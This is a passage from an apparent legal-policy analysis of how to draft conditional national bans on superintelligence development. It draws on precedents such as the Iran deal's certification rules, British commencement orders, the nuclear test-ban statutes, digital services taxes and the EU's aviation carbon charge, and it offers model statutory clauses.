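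After that, the Act required the President to decide every 90 days whether he could certify four things. *The Effect of Non-Certification under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) lists them. Three were mostly factual: that Iran was implementing the agreement transparently and verifiably, that it had no uncured material breach, and that it had done nothing that would significantly advance a weapons programme. The fourth was a judgement that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done and vital to American national security.

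The Obama administration certified, for example in the U.S. Department of State's *House Document 114-83* (2015). The Trump administration also certified in April 2017, but in the same letter to Congress it called Iran a leading sponsor of terrorism and announced a review of the deal, PBS reported. The administration certified again in July. By August, Trump had told aides that he might refuse next time, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017).

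Trump refused to certify on 13 October 2017, two days before the deadline, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. He did not need to find that Iran had cheated, because his formal ground was that the sanctions relief was no longer proportionate. The refusal did not itself restore any sanctions. It gave Congress 60 days to restore them through a faster procedure, which Congress did not use. In May 2018, Trump left the deal under powers he already had, without using the deal's separate snapback mechanism at the UN.

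Combining the factual questions with the fourth is a problem for a superintelligence ban, because observers abroad could not tell whether a refusal to certify reflected China's conduct or the president's own preference. If Congress wants the president to be able to refuse for reasons of national security, it should give him that power in a separate clause that names it, so that he would have to admit he was using it.

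Repeated certification creates a further risk. Suppose a ban lasts only as long as the President renews a certificate every 90 days, and each time there is a 5% chance of refusal for reasons unrelated to the other countries. The ban then has only a 44% chance of surviving the 16 renewals in a four-year term. A single certificate that stands until somebody proves a breach avoids most of that risk.

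### Five possible certifiers

| Certifier | Speed | Technical expertise | Access to intelligence | Incentive to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Days | Borrowed from agencies | Full | Strong, in either direction |
| Agency head | Weeks to years | Good, if the agency has staff | Good | Strong if the President can dismiss the head |
| Independent panel | Months | Best | Only with security clearances | Weak, apart from ties to industry |
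| Congress, by joint resolution | Months, or never | Limited | Partial, through committees | Members can vote on the ban instead of the facts |
| Court | Years | Limited | Mostly what the parties produce | Weakest |

The President is the fastest and best-informed certifier, and the one courts are most comfortable with, but he also has the most at stake. Madison wanted the condition to be true and Trump wanted to get out of the deal, so a president can err in either direction. American courts have been very reluctant to review a president's finding or order him to make one, much as Story was in 1812.

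An agency head works for the President and will usually reach the conclusion the President prefers. But people can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and a court can set aside an agency's unlawful decision or order it to make one it has unlawfully delayed. How much a lawsuit can achieve depends on the wording of the trigger. In the 1980s the law required the commerce secretary to certify any country whose whaling would "diminish the effectiveness" of international conservation rules, which would lead to sanctions. Japan exceeded its quota, and the secretary agreed not to certify it if it gave up commercial whaling by 1988. In Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society (1986), the Supreme Court upheld his decision five to four because the phrase left him room to decide. If Congress had written "exceeds its quota", he could hardly have refused to certify Japan.

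An independent panel of scientists and former inspectors would have the least reason to distort the facts, but making its decision binding is legally risky. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh warned that delegating power to officials whom the President cannot dismiss raises serious constitutional problems. It would be safer to follow the arrangement the majority approved, in which a private company calculated what the telephone companies owed. This was lawful because the Federal Communications Commission appointed the company's board, could revise its figures and made the final decision. Gorsuch, dissenting, noted that most of the company's directors represented the industry or groups that benefited from the money. A panel on superintelligence would draw on a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the laboratories it would close, so the statute needs rules on conflicts of interest.

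Making Congress the certifier would leave the condition almost pointless, because a joint resolution must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, just as a new ban would. A fast-track procedure can shorten the debate, but the Congressional Research Service (2015) notes in its account of the Iran rules that each chamber can change such a procedure at any time. Congress is more useful as a check on another certifier. The ban could take effect once the condition was certified unless Congress passed a resolution to stop it, which would put the burden on opponents, as it did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015.

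A court would be the most neutral certifier but the least practical, because federal judges decide only disputes between real parties and can't issue opinions on request. If a statute named no certifier, a judge would first consider whether the condition had been met when the government prosecuted somebody, and the defendant would have had to guess the answer beforehand. Ingersoll made this complaint in the Aurora case, that every man had to "ascertain the fact for himself".

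The best arrangement probably divides the work. An expert panel would publish its findings, and a cabinet secretary would then have to make a formal decision on the same narrow question. In an American statute it might read:

> (a) The Panel shall report publicly whether each named state has enacted an equivalent prohibition and begun to enforce it.
>
> (b) Within 30 days after the Panel reports that each named state has done so, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish a finding on that question alone, with reasons.
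>
> (c) Section 1 takes effect 60 days after the Secretary finds that each named state has done so. The Secretary may withdraw the finding before that day if new evidence shows that it was wrong.

The secretary could still disagree with the panel, but only publicly and on factual grounds. Subsection (c) provides the power to correct an early mistake, which Madison lacked, and gives laboratories two months to stop.

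A company that had to close a project could easily show a court that it was harmed by a mistaken finding that the condition had been met. Someone who feared superintelligence would find it much harder to show a concrete injury from a mistaken finding that the condition had not been met. State governments may have a better chance, since the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue in 2007 over a federal refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. Congress could expressly give states the right to challenge the secretary's finding, although a court would still have to agree that the refusal to certify had harmed them.

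## Making sure a waiting law can start

A British conditional ban would not face the American limits on delegation, because Parliament can make an Act begin on any event it chooses. But a minister usually has to start the Act, and it may be impossible to force the minister to do so. A government that opposed a ban on superintelligence but did not want to vote against it could let the bill pass and then never bring the Act into force.

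### How an Act begins

Under the Interpretation Act 1978, a British Act that gives no starting date comes into force at the beginning of the day it receives Royal Assent. Many Acts set a date or an interval instead, such as the three months in ControlAI's draft. Who Runs Britain's *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?* explains the remaining method, a commencement order, which is a short piece of secondary legislation in which a minister sets the date.

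Commencement orders exist because officials may need time to write forms, hire staff or consult the people affected, and nobody can be sure in advance how long that will take. But the usual wording is that an Act starts on such day as the minister "may" appoint, with no deadline. A government can therefore keep an Act from starting by doing nothing, whereas getting rid of an Act already in force takes a repeal bill and votes in both Houses.

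The *Easter Act 1928* has still not started after 98 years. It would put Easter on the Sunday after the second Saturday in April, and it can start only by an Order in Council, a formal order of the monarch on ministers' advice, after both Houses approve a draft. The government must also consider any official opinion from the churches. The Act does not require churches or other countries to agree. Yet while the bill was still in the Commons, a New Zealand newspaper reported that people around Parliament expected Easter to go on moving for years, because governments and churches would have to agree first (Manawatu Herald's *A Fixed Easter*, 1928). In 1946 the Home Secretary, James Chuter Ede, gave the churches' failure to agree as his reason for not starting the Act (Hansard, the official record of Parliament). A bill to force a start reached the Lords in 1999, and in 2015 another minister,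 Jo Swinson, said the government had no plans to start the Act in the near future (Law & Religion UK's *The date of Easter*).

Ministers thus turned a duty to listen to the churches into a requirement that the churches agree. Because the Act doesn't contain that requirement, it doesn't specify which churches must agree or how to show that they have. A superintelligence law that let a minister decide when it starts could acquire a similar unwritten condition, such as "when our competitors are ready".

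In a more recent case, the government itself kept the law from starting. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to check that their users were adults. The government appointed a regulator and set 15 July 2019 as the start date. A month before, it postponed the checks because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules. In October 2019 it said it would not start Part 3 at all and would pursue the same aim through a wider law on online harms. That law, the Online Safety Act 2023, repealed Part 3. Its own age checks took full effect in July 2025, eight years after Parliament first voted for age checks. Several companies that had built age-checking systems for the 2017 Act sued the government.

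Britain appears to have no official count of legal provisions that have never been brought into force. The government's legislation website marks provisions as "prospective", but it uses the same label for text that is in force and due to change, so counting the labels would overstate the total. Since 2008, departments have been expected to send Parliament a memorandum three to five years after an Act passes, listing any provisions not yet in force. A superintelligence ban could not safely wait that long for a check on whether it had started.

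### What a court will and won't order

The leading British case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Fire Brigades Union* (1995). Since 1964 the government had compensated victims of violent crime under a scheme with no basis in statute. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 wrote the scheme into law, but those provisions were to start on a day chosen by the Home Secretary, and none was ever chosen. In 1993 the government announced that it would not start them. It then used the prerogative, the powers that ministers hold without an Act of Parliament, to introduce a cheaper scheme that paid a fixed sum for each type of injury. The firefighters' union and others whose members were at risk of violence challenged this in court.

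The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the Home Secretary by three votes to two. He had no enforceable duty to start the provisions, but he had to keep considering when it would be right to do so. He acted unlawfully by announcing that they would never start and introducing a scheme that conflicted with them. *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit* points out that the judges could have treated the case as a challenge either to his use of the prerogative or to his failure to use the commencement power. The majority in the Court of Appeal took the first view and the majority in the Lords took the second.

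None of the judges would order the Home Secretary to name a day, because Parliament had written "may", which gave him a choice. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, in the majority, also thought that a court bringing an Act into force would come too close to legislating. The dissenters, Lords Keith and Mustill, would have left the whole dispute to Parliament. Parliament settled it later that year by passing a government bill that repealed the 1988 provisions and wrote a tariff scheme into statute.

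Under this ruling, a minister would be acting unlawfully by announcing that a superintelligence ban would never start, but probably not by reviewing the question every year and always deciding to wait. The other half of the ruling might help in an extreme case, such as a government using its prerogative to set up a state superintelligence project that made the ban pointless. Courts have not become much more willing to intervene since. Monckton Chambers' *R (British Medical Association and another) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2023), a barristers' note on a 2022 case, concludes that courts can review a decision not to start a provision, but that anyone challenging one faces "an uphill struggle".

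India's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in A.K. Roy v. Union of India (1982). Roy, an opposition member of parliament, was detained without trial under a national security ordinance. A section of the 44th Amendment to the constitution, passed in 1978, would have let the state hold someone without an advisory board's approval for only two months instead of three. The amendment let the government start different sections on different dates, and in 1979 it started most of them but not this one. Three of the five judges refused to order the government to start it, reasoning that Parliament had left the timing to the government and could itself hold the government to account. The two dissenters held that the power came with a duty to act within a reasonable time. The section is apparently still not in force.

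In Aeltemesh Rein v. Union of India (1988), the Indian court went a little further and gave the government six months to consider whether to start a 1961 provision on lawyers' right to practise. The provision took effect in 2011. A court can thus order a minister to consider starting a law, but the duty to start it has to come from the statute. If the drafter writes that the minister "must, within 30 days" start the law, instead of "may", a court can enforce that duty.

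### The statutes that waited for the test-ban treaty

The closest precedents for a conditional ban on a dangerous technology are the national laws passed to carry out the test-ban treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it. Britain's *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to cause a nuclear explosion, except in an armed conflict. It applies to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 March 1998, and Britain ratified the treaty on 6 April.

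In July 2026, the official legislation site still marked the 1998 Act as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Its commencement section doesn't mention the treaty and lets the Secretary of State start the Act on any day, so ministers are choosing to wait for the treaty and could end the wait with a single order. A separate anti-terrorism law of 2001 made it a crime to cause a nuclear weapon explosion, but unlike the 1998 Act, it lets the government authorise one.

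Under its own text, Australia's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Act 1998* was to begin on a day fixed by proclamation, no earlier than the treaty's entry into force for Australia. This was worse than the British version, because a government that wanted to start the ban early had no power to do so. As in Britain, a government that didn't want the ban could also leave it unstarted after the treaty took effect.

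The Australian parliament rewrote the clause five years later, in the *Non-Proliferation Legislation Amendment Act 2003*. The government could now start most of the Act by proclamation, part by part, without waiting for the treaty. Any of those parts it had not yet started would start automatically on the day the treaty entered into force for Australia. Only the international inspections and some powers to enter land for monitoring stations had to wait for the treaty. The ban took effect on 11 June 2004, according to the *Annual Report 2003-2004* of ASNO, Australia's non-proliferation office.

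| | Britain, 1998 | Australia, 1998 | Australia, since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the ban | A minister, by order | The government, by proclamation | The government, by proclamation |
| Can it start before the treaty? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it start automatically with the treaty? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the ban in force? | No | No, until the clause changed | Yes, since June 2004 |

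In 2005 the Government of Australia told the UN that the Act carried out the treaty ahead of its entry into force. *Nuclear Tests* (2015), a chapter in a handbook for parliamentarians, presents the Act as model legislation. Acting early was easy for Australia, which had no nuclear weapons and lost nothing by banning its own tests. Britain had nuclear weapons, but it had stopped testing in 1991 and had already ratified a treaty banning tests, so it would not have lost much by starting its Act either. It probably left the Act unstarted more from neglect than strategy. That is a discouraging precedent for a superintelligence ban, which a government would have real reasons not to start.

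### Remedies for a law that never starts

Other parliaments have limited the wait. Australian Acts that start by proclamation usually have a default start date. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, for example, was to start the day after a three-month period from Royal Assent ended, unless the government started it sooner. It began on that default date, 11 July 2018. A minister who wants more time has to ask parliament for it.

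An Act can also start without a minister's decision. One part of a 2012 Australian cybercrime law was set to start when the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention came into force for Australia, which happened on 1 March 2013 (Cyber Policy Portal). But the convention had existed for years, so Australia could trigger the start itself by joining. An automatic start is harder when somebody must judge whether a Chinese rule is equivalent to a British Act.

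Canada's Statutes Repeal Act of 2008 removes old laws that were never brought into force. Each year the justice minister must give Parliament a list of provisions that received assent at least nine years earlier and still need a government order to start. Anything on the list is repealed at the end of that year unless the government starts it or either chamber votes to keep it. Canada's 1998 nuclear test-ban statute has appeared on the list, and the Senate has repeatedly voted to keep it. The vote takes the Senate a few minutes a year, and the government has to say publicly why the law is still waiting. Nine years is far too long for a law on superintelligence, but the method would work with a shorter period.

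Reporting duties are weaker, because a minister who must tell Parliament every six months whether the named states have acted can repeat the same paragraph each time. The reports are still useful if they have to state facts, such as which foreign laws the government has examined and what each one lacks, because a foreign government could then see what to change. They would also give a court a record to examine if the minister refused to start the ban for reasons unrelated to the foreign laws.

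### A long-stop that starts the ban or ends it

A long-stop date is a deadline on which a waiting ban either takes effect unconditionally or lapses. A date that starts the ban prevents a reluctant minister from defeating it by waiting, but it weakens the offer to other countries. In the first game described earlier, a rival scored 3 for joining a conditional ban and 1 for staying out. If the rival knows that the ban will start in two years whatever the rival does, it can stay out, wait, and then score 4 by racing alone. The condition therefore gives it no reason to join.

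A long-stop date that ends the law keeps the offer to a rival intact, because a rival that lets the date pass goes back to a race in which both countries score 1. It also keeps a forgotten, dormant criminal law from staying on the books. The drawback is that opponents of the ban can win by delay, as opponents of food labelling did in Maine. A minister who refuses to certify a condition that has been met would also end the law, just as another country's refusal to join the ban would.

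The better choice therefore depends partly on which of the earlier views of superintelligence a legislature holds. If it believes superintelligence would destroy its builder, halting alone is no worse than racing, so a starting long-stop has no downside and an ending one would be reckless. If it is mostly worried about losing a race, an ending long-stop fits better. Most parliaments will contain both groups, and the first may vote for the law only if it has a starting long-stop.

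A drafter can avoid much of the dilemma by writing a separate rule for each of the two reasons a ban might still be waiting. If the named states have acted but the minister has not, the ban should start anyway. If the named states have not acted, the legislature should have to vote on whether to keep waiting, because by then lawmakers will know more about the technology and the rival's intentions than when they passed the law. They could also vote to start the ban alone.

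The date should be close, because a ban that could wait four years, as Maine's labelling law did, might still be waiting when it is too late to prevent anything. Two years would give another large country time to pass a law, if it wanted to, without a long delay.

### Starting the machinery before the ban

A government can prepare for a treaty by starting some provisions of an Act before others, which is called partial commencement. Australia did this with its Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994. According to ASNO, the sections that set up a national office took effect in February 1995, more than two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The provisions that relied on the convention started with the treaty on 29 April 1997, and the last inspection rules followed in August 2000. Britain did something similar when leaving Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Ministers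 started parts of the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 in October 2018, while the country was still a member (*The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2018*).

A conditional ban on superintelligence could divide in the same way:

| Provision | Start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large computing facilities | At Royal Assent | Inspectors need to know where the chips are |
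| Reporting of large training runs | At Royal Assent | It shows how close laboratories are to the prohibited level |
| Hiring and training inspectors | At Royal Assent | It takes a year or more |
| Protection for whistle-blowers | At Royal Assent | It costs a country no advantage |
| Panel that assesses foreign laws | At Royal Assent | It has to exist before the trigger |
| Foreign inspections | With a treaty or agreement | Other countries must allow the same |
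| Offence of developing superintelligence | When the trigger is met | It is the sacrifice that the condition protects |

Under the early provisions, companies would spend some money and lose some secrecy, and foreign competitors wouldn't face the same duties. That burden is much smaller than giving up the technology. In return, the government could enforce the ban from its first day, and other states would have some evidence that it meant to.

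In Australia's test-ban law, the ban is in force but the inspection provisions are not, because the inspectors are to come from an international organisation that the treaty has not yet created. A superintelligence law should not delay inspections in this way, because domestic inspectors need no treaty and a ban that nobody can check does little to win a rival's cooperation.

If parts of an Act can start separately, the government may start only the parts it likes. In A.K. Roy's case, the Indian government had done this with the amendment, leaving out the protection it didn't like. The Act itself should therefore fix when each part starts and leave the minister no power to choose.

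### Fair notice of a new crime

The people bound by a ban that carries a life sentence must know when it starts. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, requires a criminal law to be accessible and its effects reasonably foreseeable. An engineer in Cambridge can read a British statute, but she can't be expected to follow the National People's Congress to find out whether her job has become illegal. Even experts can miss changes to domestic law. In R v Chambers (2008), the Court of Appeal was about to decide a tobacco-smuggling case when it learned that the regulations everyone had relied on had not applied to tobacco for seven years.

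The test-ban treaty gives ample warning because it enters into force 180 days after the last required ratification. The Australian Act also requires the minister to announce the date in the government's official gazette, although the provisions would start even without the announcement. A foreign statute may come without warning, so a conditional ban should start a fixed time after a public notice at home. Governments commonly allow several weeks. A British order of July 1991 brought a 1983 Act on nuclear material into force ten weeks later, and Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Commencement Proclamation 2024*, dated 18 July, took effect on 1 September.

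Projects already under way need a separate rule. When Australia made it a crime in 2003 to build a nuclear facility without a permit, it gave work that had already begun a six-month exemption. That would be too long for superintelligence, since a laboratory might finish a training run in that time. A better rule would allow only the steps needed to stop safely and would ban new prohibited runs from the day of the notice.

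If publication starts the clock, however, a minister could prevent the ban by never publishing. The clause has to deal with that as well:

> (1) Sections 2 to 12 come into force on the day this Act is passed.
>
> (2) Within 30 days after the Panel reports that the trigger has been met, the Secretary of State must publish either a notice confirming this or a decision, with reasons, that it has not been met.
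>
> (3) Section 1 comes into force 60 days after the notice. If the Secretary of State publishes neither document in time, section 1 comes into force 90 days after the Panel publishes its report.
>
> (4) If the trigger has not been met within two years after this Act is passed, section 1 expires unless the House of Commons votes to extend it for up to a year at a time. The Secretary of State must arrange each vote before the expiry date.

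If the minister did nothing, the ban would start under subsection (3), and laboratories would still have 90 days' notice from the panel's report. To refuse, he would have to give reasons, which a court could test against the facts. The clause includes a duty to arrange a vote because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and could otherwise let the law expire without a debate. A government with a majority could still repeal the Act, but it would have to do so in public.

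## Linking a ban already in force to a later treaty

A ban with a replacement clause takes effect at once and ends only when a multilateral treaty replaces it, so its start doesn't depend on other countries. Supporters hope that the first country's ban will push other governments to negotiate. Several governments have similarly promised to drop their taxes on technology companies once a multilateral deal replaces them. The EU, by contrast, suspended its carbon charge on airlines before a global deal was reached, to give negotiators time to finish one.

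### Four promises to end a tax

A digital services tax takes a few per cent of the revenue that very large technology companies earn from a country's users, for example through advertising. Governments introduced it because companies pay ordinary corporate tax mainly where they have offices and staff, so a country with millions of users but few offices collects little.

From 2019, governments presented these taxes as stopgaps that they would drop once the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reached an agreement on how to share the right to tax such companies. They tied the taxes to that agreement in four ways.

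| Country | Tax | Tie to the agreement | Who ends the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3%, from 2020 | Repeal clause: the provisions "are repealed" when rules from international agreements on taxing the digital economy take effect | Nobody has to act |
| UK | 2%, from 2020 | Review duty: the Treasury had to report to Parliament by the end of 2025. Ministers also promised to end the tax once "an appropriate international solution" was in place | Parliament |
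| Canada | 3%, from 2024, on revenue back to 2022 | Delayed start: the government held the tax back until 2024 to give the treaty time | Parliament |
| France | 3%, from 2019 | Political promise, with a yearly report to Parliament on the talks | Parliament |

Italy's clause is the firmest because it doesn't depend on a later government keeping a promise. But it doesn't specify a treaty, its members or its minimum content, so a weak agreement might be enough to repeal the tax. The British review duty only gives Parliament information.

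PwC's *Canada intends to rescind its Digital Services Tax Act* (2025) explains that Canada's delayed digital services tax applied to revenue earned since January 2022, so companies gained nothing if the treaty talks dragged on. However, the first payment covered three years of revenue and was due on 30 June 2025, which made it an obvious target. KPMG (2025) notes that the tax was expected to apply until the OECD treaty came into force.

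### Why the treaty did not arrive

The OECD released the text in October 2023. According to BDO's *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, it covers companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where their customers live could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. If a company made €30 billion in profit on €100 billion in revenue, €20 billion would be above the margin, and those countries could together tax €5 billion of it. In return, according to Taylor Wessing, countries would have to remove the digital services taxes listed in the treaty and could not introduce new ones. Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of the text, and the OECD did not open it for signature.

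The entry-into-force rule was a larger obstacle. At least 30 states must ratify, and together they must hold 600 points. The treaty allocates points according to where the covered companies have their headquarters. The usual count is 999 points in total, of which the United States has 486, though OECD Pillars, a website that follows the negotiations, gives the total as 1,000.

The states other than the United States have 513 points in total (999 − 486), 87 short of the 600 required. Any state with at least 400 points has a veto, so the United States would keep its veto even if the usual count overstated its points by 80. If it ratified, 29 other states with 114 points between them would be enough. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because a treaty that shares out the profits of American companies would achieve little without the United States.

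American ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and was never close. The negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline and still had no consensus the following January (EY 2025). On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that earlier American commitments to the OECD tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, believes the treaty has probably missed its chance to settle the dispute.

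The United States wanted the taxes to end, but it prolonged them by staying out of the agreement, since Italy's repeal clause and the British and French promises all depended on it. It could have ended them by ratifying, but threatening tariffs was easier. A country's promise to drop its law in favor of a treaty puts pressure on other countries only if joining the treaty is their easiest way to get rid of that law.

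### Leverage or exposure

There is some evidence that digital services taxes led the United States to negotiate. After France passed its tax in 2019, the United States prepared tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods. In 2021 it prepared tariffs on goods from six other countries, but it suspended all of these tariffs. In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed on the outline of the OECD deal and promised not to impose new digital services taxes until the end of 2023 or until the treaty took effect, whichever came first.

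The United States then made a separate truce with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK. The five could keep their taxes while the treaty was pending, and the United States dropped its tariff plans. A company that paid more under a national tax from 2022 than it would have owed under the treaty could later claim the difference as a credit. If it had paid €30 million and would have owed €20 million, it would get a €10 million credit. The countries extended the truce once, to June 2024, and then it lapsed. The treaty never took effect, so no company received a credit.

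The taxes were not the only reason for the 2021 deal. The OECD had been working on the problem since 2013, and the Biden administration, which took office in January 2021, wanted the other half of the package, a global minimum tax. Still, the administration gave up tariffs to get the taxes removed, which suggests that the taxes were useful in bargaining.

Canada, by contrast, stayed out of the 2021 truce and started its digital services tax in 2024. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to resume negotiations with U.S* (2025). On 29 June, the day before the first payment was due, the Canadian government announced that it would halt collection and repeal the tax. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) still said that Canada preferred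 an agreement that would "replace national digital services taxes". Canada instead got renewed talks, with a deal to follow by 21 July. That date passed without one, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

About three quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, a far larger share than Britain's or France's. That probably explains much of why the European taxes survived and Canada's did not. The UK kept its tax into 2026 despite a threat in April of a "big tariff", according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), an article for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In June, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, whatever trade deal it had signed, Xinhua reported in *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).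 It is unclear which law would allow this, since the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February.

American threats also won concessions on the global minimum tax. The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026) reported in January that 147 countries had accepted exemptions for large American companies after Trump threatened to leave the framework and Republican lawmakers proposed a "revenge tax" on foreign firms.

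The taxes helped to produce an agreement in 2021, but they could not hold the United States to it after a change of government. The countries that had introduced the taxes first then faced retaliation without the treaty that was supposed to end the dispute.

### Suspending a law to make room for a treaty

The EU's emissions trading system requires companies to hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they often have to buy these allowances. A 2008 law extended the system to airlines from 2012, covering every flight into or out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A reciprocity clause in the law let the EU exempt flights arriving from countries with climate measures of their own.

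China forbade its airlines to take part in the EU's emissions trading system, and the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid US airlines to do so. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents for a year, so that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, could agree on a global scheme. The EU kept charging for flights within the European Economic Area.

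| EU measure | Long-haul flights exempt until | What the EU was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, April 2013 | End of 2012 | ICAO's assembly in autumn 2013 |
| Regulation, April 2014 | End of 2016 | The global scheme ICAO had promised for 2016 |
| Regulation, December 2017 | End of 2023 | The scheme's first years of operation |
| Directive, May 2023 | End of 2026 | A Commission assessment of the scheme |
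| Commission proposal, July 2026 | End of 2032 | A second assessment |

ICAO did agree on a scheme called CORSIA in 2016, so the suspension may have helped. But CORSIA requires much less of airlines than the EU system does. From 2028 they must buy offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, only for emissions above 85% of their 2019 level. If airlines emitted 100 tonnes in 2019 and 110 in 2030, they would offset 25 tonnes under CORSIA, while the EU system would require allowances for all 110.

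The 2023 directive required the Commission to judge by 1 July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough and whether the participating countries accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If not, the Commission had to propose extending the EU charge to flights leaving Europe, "as appropriate". Before the Commission gave its judgement, several member states defended the existing split between the two schemes in a joint paper, which the Council of the EU circulated, and urged the Commission to stick to evaluating.

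The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 17 July, found that CORSIA failed both parts of the test but did not propose charging all departing flights. The current limits would stay until the end of 2028, and from 2029 to 2032 the charge would also cover departures to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. These include Istanbul and Dubai but not airports in the United States, China, India or Brazil. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA. The Commission would judge CORSIA again by July 2032 and could then propose either narrowing the charge again or, according to GreenAir News, extending it to all departing flights.

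The two countries whose protests had led to the "stop the clock" suspension in 2012 thus stayed exempt after the scheme meant to replace the law had failed its test. De Briant (2026) reads the limit as an attempt to avoid another backlash from them. ICAO still objected that the narrower plan could charge airlines twice, and Lampert (2026) reported in *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* that Middle Eastern countries had challenged it at an ICAO meeting in November.

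The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal and aim to do so in the first quarter of 2027. But the current suspension ends on 31 December 2026, and Destination 2050, an alliance of aviation companies, has warned that the full scope will then return automatically. Lawmakers could still change the rules retroactively, since airlines do not hand over allowances for 2027 flights until September 2028.

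Every suspension had an expiry date, but lawmakers extended it each time because the countries that had threatened to retaliate were still ready to do so. For carbon dioxide, the harm from such a delay grows with each year that flights go uncharged. A superintelligence ban suspended for negotiations could fail completely during one such extension, because a laboratory needs to build superintelligence only once. A government should therefore never offer to suspend the ban just to get talks started.

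### How a superintelligence ban should give way

Governments had a practical reason to promise that their taxes would end, because a company subject to both a national tax and a treaty would pay twice. Overlapping bans do not create this problem, since a laboratory is no worse off for being forbidden the same thing twice. In Britain, a treaty does not create criminal offences by itself, so if a clause repealed the national ban on the day a treaty entered into force, building superintelligence would become legal there until Parliament passed another Act. It is better to keep the national ban and use it to carry out the treaty, as the British and Australian nuclear test-ban Acts were written to do.

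A replacement clause would also give rivals little reason to negotiate. The United States wanted European countries to drop their digital taxes, whereas a country racing to build superintelligence would be happy for Britain to keep its ban forever. A rival would care only about the measures that affect it, such as rules that close the British market to companies developing superintelligence elsewhere, or export controls on chip-making equipment. The replacement clause belongs on those measures, which could bring other countries to negotiate but could also provoke retaliation like that faced by Canada.

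The clause that ends a national ban should require the replacement treaty to be in force for the United States and China, as should a clause that starts a ban with a treaty. A political agreement should not count, since the 2021 tax agreement had broad support and still produced no treaty. A useful second condition, taken from the EU's aviation test, is that the treaty be strong enough to replace the ban.

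A minister should not have the power to lift the measures alone. Canada's government stopped collecting its tax within days of a foreign threat, before Parliament had voted to repeal it. The Commission made an honest finding about CORSIA but adjusted its proposal to suit the strongest objectors. A drafter can separate the finding from the decision to lift the measures by having the expert panel publish the finding and requiring the legislature to vote before anything lapses.

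A treaty might be weaker than the national ban, for example by exempting military laboratories or banning only systems trained above a certain size. The stricter national rule should then continue, but that works only if the treaty allows it. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties adopt stricter measures than it requires, whereas the OECD tax treaty would have barred national digital taxes altogether. Negotiators should insist on the Montreal approach. The Commission's July proposal treats shipping similarly. If the UN's maritime body adopts a carbon price, the EU would review its own charge before the new one started and reduce it only as far as that caused "no environmental backsliding".

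In a British Act in which section 1 is the ban and Part 3 contains the market and export restrictions, the clause might read:

> (1) Section 1 remains in force after a treaty on artificial superintelligence takes effect, and applies even to conduct that the treaty permits.
>
> (2) Part 3 is suspended if both Houses of Parliament so resolve after the Panel reports that the treaty (a) is in force for the United Kingdom, the United States and China, (b) prohibits everything that section 1 prohibits, for governments as well as companies, and (c) has inspectors at work in each of those states.
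>
> (3) The suspension ends 30 days after the Panel reports that any of these conditions is no longer met.

Subsection (2) suspends Part 3 instead of repealing it because Parliament would have to pass a new Act to restore a repealed law if the treaty collapsed. Keeping the restrictions in Part 3 separate from the ban in section 1 also limits what a foreign government can achieve with threats. A government under the pressure that Canada faced could ask Parliament to give up the restrictions and still keep the ban.

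## Suspending the ban when another state breaks it

A country whose ban is in force can end up halting alone if another state secretly breaks its own ban. A suspension clause lets the first country resume development. The clause must specify who may allege a breach, what evidence is needed, how long the country must wait before suspending its ban, and how much of the ban it may lift. Governments have written such rules for nuclear tests, Iranian uranium and battleships, and several of these rules have since been used or disputed.

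### The American ban on nuclear tests

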